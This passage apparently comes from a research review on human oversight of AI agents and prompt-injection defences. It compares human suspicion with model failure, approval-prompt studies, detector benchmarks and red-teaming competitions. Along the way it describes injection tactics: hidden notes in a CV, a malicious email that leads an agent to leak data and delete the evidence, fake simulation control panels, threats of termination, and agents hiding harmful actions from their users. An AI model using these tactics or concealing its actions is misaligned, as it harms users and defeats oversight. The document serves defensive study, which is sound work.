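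Gupta and Tembey tested five existing methods for detecting injections from a model's internal activity, using 2,000 attacks on each of two models. They separated the attacks that succeeded from those that failed. The scores below give the probability that a random attack produces a stronger signal than a random harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the method measures | Successful attacks: Qwen / Gemma | Failed attacks: Qwen / Gemma |
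|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.75 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Attention to the outside text | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Role confusion | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Recent exposure to an injection | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.62 |

The first two methods respond more strongly to attacks that fail, and the other three to attacks that succeed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtler one influences the model without being recognised. If so, recognition protects a model to some extent, even though models often follow injections they can identify. If people are also most suspicious of blatant injections, their suspicion should be highest for attacks that fail, which would produce the useful negative phi.

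The division has an exception, since the method trained to detect mere exposure to an injection gave its strongest signal for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey also replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with versions that succeeded after they added a line presenting the instruction as authoritative, so some of the signals may reflect that wording and not the success of the attack.

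### The missing human ratings

There appears to be no published study in which people rated how suspicious injected instructions looked and researchers measured how often models followed the same instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) is related, as it examines both how visible injections on public web pages are to people and how well they work on language models. But visibility is only a precondition for suspicion, since a reader can see an instruction without finding it suspicious.

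The pages in BrowseSafe++ would suit such a study. Chen and colleagues kept only injections that appear in the page's screenshot, so a person could in principle see every one. Each attacked page has a clean version, so researchers could measure the false alarm rate, and the collection includes attacks that failed. The main difficulty is that the original injections rarely succeed. At a success rate of 2%, a sample of 500 pages would contain about ten successes, too few for a reliable correlation. Researchers would need a more vulnerable model or a set that also includes revised injections.

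They would also have to decide whether to show people the rendered page, which is what a user would see, or the extracted text, which is closer to what the model receives. If the page had a white instruction on a white background, people would give it a suspicion score near zero when shown the rendered page, but might give it one near the maximum when shown the extracted text.

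## What this means for people overseeing AI agents

A person overseeing an AI agent may check its actions for mistakes, or may decide in advance where it needs watching, such as which emails a human should read first. Checking works best when the person and the model fail on different items, so a weak relationship between human suspicion and model failure helps. The same weak relationship makes it harder to decide where the agent needs watching, because that requires knowing what fools the model.

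### The arithmetic of checking and forecasting

Suppose 20% of attacks fool a model, and a reviewer who sees every attack misses 40%. The share that gets past both depends on how far their errors overlap. If p and q are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the errors, then:

both fail = p·q + φ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

| Overlap between errors | Both fail | Model's failures that the reviewer catches |
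|---|---|---|
| None (φ = −0.41) | 0% | 100% |
| Independent (φ = 0) | 8% | 60% |
| Some (φ = 0.2) | 12% | 40% |
| Complete (φ = 0.61) | 20% | 0% |

The reviewer misses 40% of attacks in every row, so the detection rate alone doesn't show how much harm the reviewer prevents. If suspicious-looking attacks mostly fail against the model, the reviewer spends much of their effort catching attacks that would have done no harm.

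Suppose a forecaster has time to review only the most suspicious 10% of attacks. If suspicion is unrelated to success, those will include about 10% of the successful attacks, the same as a random sample. If suspicious-looking attacks tend to fail, they will include fewer. In the worked example near the start, where phi was −0.44, the suspicious-looking half of the attacks contained only 10 of the 60 successes. A forecaster who knew this could review the harmless-looking attacks instead, but they are hard to tell apart from genuine material.

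Suspicion can still help in real queues, where most items are genuine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are attacks, and 20 of those fool the model. In the large survey of reworded texts, people suspected about 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. At those rates, a reviewer would flag 60 attacks and 189 genuine texts, or about a quarter of the queue. Even if suspicion were unrelated to which attacks succeed, the flagged texts would include about 12 of the 20 successful ones, because the reviewer would flag 60% of attacks whether or not they fool the model.

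In some settings, people can predict when models will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models' accuracy followed human ratings of how difficult and feasible each prediction was. But nobody had chosen those questions to exploit differences between people and models, as an attacker would.

### How often people catch what a model misses

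The phishing experiments suggest that people and models can make different errors, but the human participants saw the deceptive material itself. Someone supervising an agent more often sees an action and has to approve or stop it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with a model on the same actions. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether its commands may run, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. The published totals imply this split:

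| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they missed 10.4%, slightly more than the 9.5% expected if their errors were independent. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

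The overlap between the testers' errors and the classifier's made little practical difference, because the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands. Adding a tester to the classifier would have lowered the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even if their errors had been independent, it would have fallen only to 9.5%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and people guarding their own files might well catch more.

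Tang and colleagues found a larger benefit from supervision when they tested it on dark patterns. Their 22 participants watched recordings of the agent Operator and could either let it continue or skip the task if they disagreed. They avoided 85% of the patterns on average when supervising, compared with 72% when working alone.

Much of that improvement may be due to Operator. In the earlier test without supervisors, it had avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five show more clearly what a supervisor adds:

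| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Only 10 to 12 people faced each pattern in each condition. Four of 12 people working alone avoided bad defaults, compared with 8 of 10 supervising an agent, a sizeable difference. For forced registration, the counts were 4 of 10 and 3 of 12, so the apparent harm from supervision could easily be chance. Across all 16 patterns, avoidance rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two, although the paper's text reports 14 improvements.

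Supervisors were also slightly less aware of the manipulation. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." A supervisor whose attention follows the agent will tend to overlook what the agent overlooks, so the supervisor's errors are less independent of the agent's.

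The supervisors protected themselves mostly by being ready to stop the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. But every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the results don't show how many harmless tasks this habit would interrupt.

### Noticing a compromised agent

An attacker who controls an agent can use it to deceive the person it works for. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. Each of the 303 participants worked with an agent on three of nine tasks, and in every task an attack turned the agent against its user. In one, a hidden note in a CV made a recruiting agent favour that candidate. In another, a malicious email made a mail agent leak private information and delete the evidence. After the tasks, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or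 questionable.

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of warning. With a disclaimer shown once at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every agent response, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output. Fewer participants could explain what had happened (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert).

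These figures are less precise than they look. The paper gives the group sizes as roughly 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 participants (28%) noticed an attack, so the lower percentages are probably rates per task rather than per person. An answer of "unsure" counted as noticing, and every task used a compromised agent. Some of the increase after a warning may therefore reflect a greater willingness to call anything odd.

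The alert helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. With it, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50% for web searches and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters. The share reached only 15% for travel bookings and email, where checking took more effort. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

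To show such an alert, a real system would first have to detect suspicious output. If it can do that reliably, it could also block the action, which would protect people in the three-quarters of cases where they noticed nothing. Warning the agent may be another option. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning cut deception by 24 points, though the red flag was always visible on the sites tested.

### Approving actions one at a time

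In the study by Li and colleagues, people had to notice a problem without being asked about it, whereas people who see an approval prompt are at least asked to approve an action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such prompts in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

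The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238). They could tell the two apart to some extent, but still approved many unrequested actions. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Without that call, the approval rate for overreaching actions drops to 32%.

Thirty-five percent of participants approved reading recent bank transactions, and the same share approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, though the day's tasks called for neither. However, nothing real was at stake, and approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, because a user may be glad of the phone call.

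Fatigue could make reviewers miss more in longer sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer has limited attention, so an agent that asks about every action can be less safe than one that asks only about the riskiest. Consistent with this, testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

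However, asking people to review fewer actions does not necessarily make them stricter. For another group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the people who judged all 18. Eighteen prompts in a day may be too few for fatigue to matter.

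Reviewers of agent-written code become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period. But the agents may have been producing better code, which would justify approving more of it, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

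### What the approval prompt leaves out

A reviewer may also approve a harmful action because nothing in the approval prompt looks wrong. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only the question "Allow this action?", so users have to guess what they are approving.

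*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction injected into a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the file name is ordinary and the agent is allowed to use the tool. To see the problem, the reviewer would need to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

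Even someone who sees an agent's complete command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to build a software project. The prompt shows only the usual build command, but if one of the project's components is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings.

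Attackers can also hide the action from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which people tried to hijack agents. In one example, a user asks an agent to check urgent emails and receives a harmless summary, while the agent carries out the attacker's instruction in the background.

This limits how far the experiments on suspicion apply to supervision. They mostly asked people about a picture, a page or an email, but the person approving an action may never see the material that influenced the agent. We can't infer from ratings of the material how suspicious people would find the action. An upload to an unknown address may look alarming even if the web page that prompted it looked normal. In the invoice example, the vendor's note would probably look strange to a reader, but the request to send a report would not.

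### Showing consequences and source text

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information in the prompt would help. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four prompt designs, and each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests. In the fullest design, the prompt states what the action would do given the earlier steps. For the invoices, it states that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor.

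| Reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, the user's original limits and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

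More information made a large difference, but the extra benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, the log and the consequence statement did equally badly, with 7 of 30 harmful requests approved in each case.

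Half the requests were harmful, a much higher share than in normal use. If 10 in every 1,000 were harmful, reviewers using the best design would stop about 8 of them, along with about 140 harmless ones. Reviewers would probably become more lenient if harmful requests were that rare, and would then miss more of them.

The accuracy of a consequence statement also depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test, the monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' design detected 89.2% of violations. If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary and is likely to miss it too. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the steps that support it, but they have not yet tested whether people catch incorrect statements.

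Letting reviewers see everything the agent did has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. With the existing step-by-step record, participants missed small but important errors. One ended up with garlic puffs and fries in a pizza order, and trusted the log's count of three added items when the basket showed two. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the step-by-step record.

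Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. More evidence doesn't help if people don't know which part matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same with 36 people overseeing coding agents. The overseers ran tests and inspected output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing reviewers the text that had influenced the agent. Reviewers would need to see the extracted text rather than the rendered page, because *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found about 70% of its injections in parts of a page that browsers don't display. That text could also mislead the reviewers. For this reason, the classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the outside content or the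 agent's explanations. Text from a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, which should make the classifier's errors more independent of the agent's. A human reviewer could similarly judge whether the action fits the request before reading what led to it.

### Limits that do not depend on noticing

Software can enforce some limits without anyone having to suspect the agent. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions automatically, one agent's rate of harmful actions in attacked runs fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, compared with 104 without the block. These results come from two small open-weight models and assume that the monitor can see every step. When records were incomplete and the monitor still blocked anything uncertain, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

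Making actions reversible also reduces the need to spot problems beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary state until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) and needed less input from the user. But a leaked password can't be taken back, so the system also needs limits on which files an agent may read.

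Users could set such limits themselves, but often prefer not to decide in advance. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. As a result, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action without any rules. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

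Fixed rules also can't determine whether permitted content is true. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated an agent behind strict rules on what it could send or change. Under one type of attack, 23.1% of attempts still succeeded, for example by writing a false report where the agent was allowed to write. The rate fell to 8.7% when a simulated human reviewer checked actions influenced by untrusted content. That figure depends on assumptions about how well people would do, and the experiments with real reviewers suggest they would do worse than assumed.

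### The case for human review

The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that they know what they asked for. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly permit overwriting a project's history, but the user can immediately say whether it does. Some of the 52 actions were in the test only because an employee had refused to allow them, so people were catching real problems before the classifier existed.

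People also seem to look more carefully when the decision is worth their time. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about preferences rather than safety, but they show that users read plans and object to some of them. Poor results on single-line prompts are therefore a weak guide to what people could do with better questions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, similar volunteers approved 55% or 24% of harmful requests, depending on what the prompt showed them.

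An attacker also has less opportunity to practise on a particular user than on the model. Attackers can automatically test dozens of versions of an injection against a copy of the model and keep whichever works, but they can't do this with the person who will review the action. An attack tuned to the model may therefore still look wrong to that person. In this situation, a weak link between human suspicion and model failure is an advantage, provided that the reviewer sees enough to judge and catches a reasonable share of attacks.

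Approval prompts are only part of human oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Much of this prevents harm even if nobody recognises an attack. But to decide where to set limits, developers have to predict what will fool the agent. If they relax limits wherever content looks trustworthy to them, they may remove them where the agent is most easily fooled. Records of the agent's past failures are a safer basis for that decision.

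## What this means for red-teaming data labelled by people

Many records of AI failures come from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers use the results to compare models, train detectors and decide what to fix. People shape this data when they write attacks, discard those that seem unrealistic, label items as malicious or harmless, and grade whether an attack worked. Only the grades measure how susceptible a model is, while the other steps depend on what people think an attack looks like. If human suspicion is a poor guide to model failure, the data may leave out attacks that matter.

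### How far people agree that an attack worked

Grading can be difficult too. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowdworkers try to make AI assistants say harmful things and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

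kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa across all four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The attackers reported success about 35% of the time. If reviewers judged attacks successful at the same rate, two of them would agree on 54.5% of attacks by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean they agreed on about 80%.

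Ganguli and colleagues let each rater decide what counted as harmful. They were also unsure whether crowdworkers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or chemistry. More recent projects with narrower tasks report better agreement. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two annotators who followed written criteria reached a kappa of 0.80. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a dataset in which three annotators sorted 400 responses into failed, partly successful and successful. Their agreement was 0.82 on a similar measure.

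Borderline cases are still hard to label. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a human annotator with an automated grader that judged each response five times. When the five verdicts were split, the annotator agreed with the grader 56% of the time, which was no better than chance.

Most studies now use software to grade responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 responses. The graders all agreed on 928, nearly all of them failures, and disagreed on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that one of the researchers had labelled as successes. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable than Llama-3 under one grader (4.4% versus 1.9%) and less vulnerable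 under another (3.5% versus 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

A grader's errors can also vary from one system to another. The expected result is:

measured success = true success × share of successes recognised + (1 − true success) × share of failures miscounted

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems with the same true success rate appear to have rates of 60% and 46%.

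The same problem would arise if a grader's errors depended on how an attack looked. Suppose absurd and plausible attacks both succeed 30% of the time, but the grader recognises 60% of the successful absurd attacks and 90% of the successful plausible ones. The measured success rates would be 18% and 27%, so absurd attacks would wrongly seem more likely to fail. A grader who sees only what the model did, and not the attack, can't make this mistake.

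### Filtering attacks for realism

A dataset can only contain attacks its writers thought of, so some selection happens before anyone discards an attack. About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template that asked for an insult starting with a given letter. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data had included code. In their own informal tests, the researchers found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, but the dataset had no attacks of this type.

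Other writers imitate known attacks. The 250 prompts in *AttackEval* (2026) were meant to represent those documented in published studies and online forums. The paper scores how innocuous each prompt looks with a formula that penalises obvious injection keywords, not with human ratings.

A filter for realism can then distort the measured success rate. Suppose a team collects 1,000 attacks, of which half look plausible and half look absurd, and keeps only the plausible half:

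| Plausible attacks succeed | Absurd attacks succeed | Reported rate | True rate | Working attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 200 of 300 |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 150 of 300 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 100 of 300 |

The error in the reported rate depends on how many attacks the team drops and how differently they perform:

reported rate − true rate = share dropped × (success of kept attacks − success of dropped attacks)

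For the first row, this is 0.5 × (20% − 40%), or −10 percentage points. In the second row, the average is correct but half of the working attacks are missing, which matters if the team uses the data to repair the model. In the first row, the team could fix every weakness that the kept attacks exposed and report a success rate of 0%, while up to 200 of the original 1,000 attacks still worked.

In the full set behind the first row, looking absurd correlates positively with success (phi is about +0.22). Nobody could find this correlation in the filtered data, because only plausible attacks remain (a form of range restriction). Quality filters, such as the review that discarded most of DECEPTICON's candidate tasks, may have similar effects.

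A good argument for filtering is that a test should reflect the attacks a system will actually meet. If nine in ten real attacks are plausible, the success rate in the first row becomes 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%, much closer to the filtered figure than to 30%. An absurd attack may also fail in practice because a person sees it first. Yuan and colleagues made this point about phishing pages, which must get past both the detector and the user.

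The argument is weaker for agents that read web pages and files unsupervised, since no human reader would stop the absurd attacks. Also, if absurd attacks worked twice as often, attackers would have good reason to send more of them, and the nine-in-ten figure would soon be out of date. A team could avoid the choice by keeping every attack and recording how plausible people found it. It could then report the success rate for plausible attacks, for all attacks, or for the mix it expects to face.

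### What detectors learn from labelled attacks

A "malicious" label records what the writer of a text intended, not whether the text would fool a model. A detector trained on such labels learns whatever features separate the malicious examples from the harmless ones, and those features may have little to do with intent.

Malicious and harmless examples can differ in where they came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, using a language model's internal activity as input. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising an example's source was often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless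 one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out a whole dataset for testing, this fell to 91.2%.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for specific shortcuts by testing defences on harmless text. They studied StruQ and SecAlign, which train a language model on examples to resist injected instructions. In one experiment, each prompt contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions. The table shows how often the models refused each question on a test of general knowledge:

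| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the training data, injected instructions often come late in the prompt, and the models seem to have learned to reject whatever comes late. A person would not find an exam question suspicious because it came second. The models could have learned this rule even if every label was correct.

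Li and colleagues also tested five separate detectors on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Removing those words cut the share of prompts that ProtectAI v2 flagged from 53.9% to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's share from 11.5% to 1.7%. The other three detectors had flagged between 58.5% and 87.6% of the prompts, and their rates fell by only 1 to 11 points. Trigger words therefore explain most of two detectors' false alarms on these prompts and few of the others'. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, but comparing that rate with 53.9% exaggerates the effect of the words, because the two sets of prompts differed in other ways.

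### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

These shortcuts make it hard to choose a detector by its benchmark score. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Liu tested fifteen detectors on the material an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and customer records. He used two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. He first replayed these calls without an attack, which gave him outputs that were certain to be harmless. He then planted an attack, replayed the calls, and labelled any output that changed as injected, so nobody had to judge whether a text looked malicious.

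The third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions. For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless items, then measured the share of injections it caught. These are six of the fifteen:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |
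| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Wolf Defender | 4% | 74% | 91% |

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one gave almost no information about its rank on the other. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.28, which means they ranked about 64% of pairs in the same order. With only fifteen detectors, the relationship between the agent benchmarks could still be moderately strong, and Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did well on both.

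PIGuard's training data helps explain its results. It included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. None of them contained the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but his test attacks came from the same source and he inserted them into the same kinds of document. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on the wording of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs' training data included none of the benchmarks' attacks, as far as Liu could tell, but it did include instructions planted in tool outputs.

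Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data, and that benchmark scores mostly measure this resemblance. The evidence is strong for PIGuard but more suggestive for the other detectors, since only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough for him to check.

False alarms were more consistent. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of harmless tool outputs, but those that flagged the most on one agent benchmark also tended to flag the most on the other (τ = 0.67). PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message containing only "Password updated." A human reviewer would hardly find that suspicious, so a detector trained on labelled attacks can't be used as a proxy for human suspicion either.

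### Attacks labelled by their outcome

Red-teaming competitions collect a different kind of data, because contestants attack real models and the organisers record the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

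In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the agent's actions, then a language model scored its final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always that the reply gave no sign of the attack. Every score had to exceed 7. The judging model did not see the injected text, so the attack's appearance could not affect the scores. But no people judged the replies, and the organisers had not tuned the threshold on this data. "Concealed" therefore means that a model found no sign of the attack in the reply, not that the injected text looked harmless to a person.

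Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. When Gemini took the harmful action, its reply concealed this well enough to pass the second check about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus. These rates may be slightly low, because the organisers judged only the quarter of attempts that contestants submitted and counted the rest as failures.

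The organisers built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from those that had succeeded, with at most nine for each model in each scenario. They ran these on all the original models and two new ones. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus and 45% against Gemini, about five times the rates in the competition. Someone who saw only the benchmark results would greatly overestimate how often a typical attempt works.

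Attacks that fooled Opus, the most resistant model, also tended to work on the others. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that beat Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. As with detectors of AI-written text, one suspicion score per attack can't predict success equally well on every model, but it might still predict how many models an attack fools.

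The full benchmark could support a limited test of this, since an attack that fooled one model often failed on another. The publicly available part can't support the test because its 95 attacks all worked on Qwen and on none of the commercial models, so each model has the same recorded outcome for every attack. The UK and US government institutes for AI security hold the complete data, including failed attacks.

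*Render Before Reading* (2026), a smaller project, also recorded failures. Seven professional red-teamers spent 144 hours writing 2,894 injections, of which 386 worked on at least one model.

### What attackers find and raters may miss

Contestants can see how a model responds and try again, whereas someone who rates or filters attacks usually has only the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how much this feedback helps in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using automated methods and a contest with over 500 participants. On 29 scenarios attempted by both contestants and an automated search, the search found a working attack in 69%. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

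A fixed set of attacks can make a model look much safer than the automated search does. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence, but the automated search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's request as a routine step in the user's task, such as notifying a coordinator before opening a list of participants. A rater who saw only the injected sentence would have little reason to call it malicious, and a detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many genuine office messages. To judge it properly, the rater would need to know what the user had asked for and whether the step was necessary.

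Other successful attacks are so strange that a realism filter might well remove them. In one template from the large competition, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Some contestants threatened the agent with penalties and termination. Imitating the agent's reasoning had the highest success rate of any strategy, as one would expect from role confusion. That rate was 4.3%, not far above the average of about 3%.

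People who only read the attacks could therefore make mistakes in both directions, passing the routine-looking requests and discarding the simulation.

Contest data has its own biases. Nasr and colleagues rewarded the shortest successful attacks, so contestants had no reason to make them look natural. Success rates also depend on who takes part. In one of their tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a detector and 23.8% with one. The detector almost certainly didn't help the attackers, so the difference probably arose because different people tried the two versions or the same people had improved with practice.

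### A dataset that pairs suspicion with outcomes

The competitions provide data on both successful and failed attacks. To test human suspicion directly, researchers mainly still need people to rate those same attacks.

Nobody could rate all 271,588 attempts, but a sample would be enough if researchers drew the failures at random. In the earlier example of 200 attacks, 10 of the 100 suspicious-looking ones and 50 of the 100 harmless-looking ones succeeded. The odds of success were 10/90 for the suspicious-looking attacks and 50/50 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of one-ninth. If researchers keep all 60 successes and a random 60 of the 140 failures, they can expect about 39 suspicious-looking failures and 21 harmless-looking ones. The odds ratio is still about one-ninth, although phi changes from −0.44 to −0.49. Researchers who record what share of the failures they kept can also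 estimate the original phi.

The raters should not know which items are attacks or which attacks worked. They should also see genuine material in the same format. One group could judge the rendered page while another judges the extracted text. Asking raters separately how realistic each item seems would show whether the attacks they want to discard are also the ones they find suspicious.

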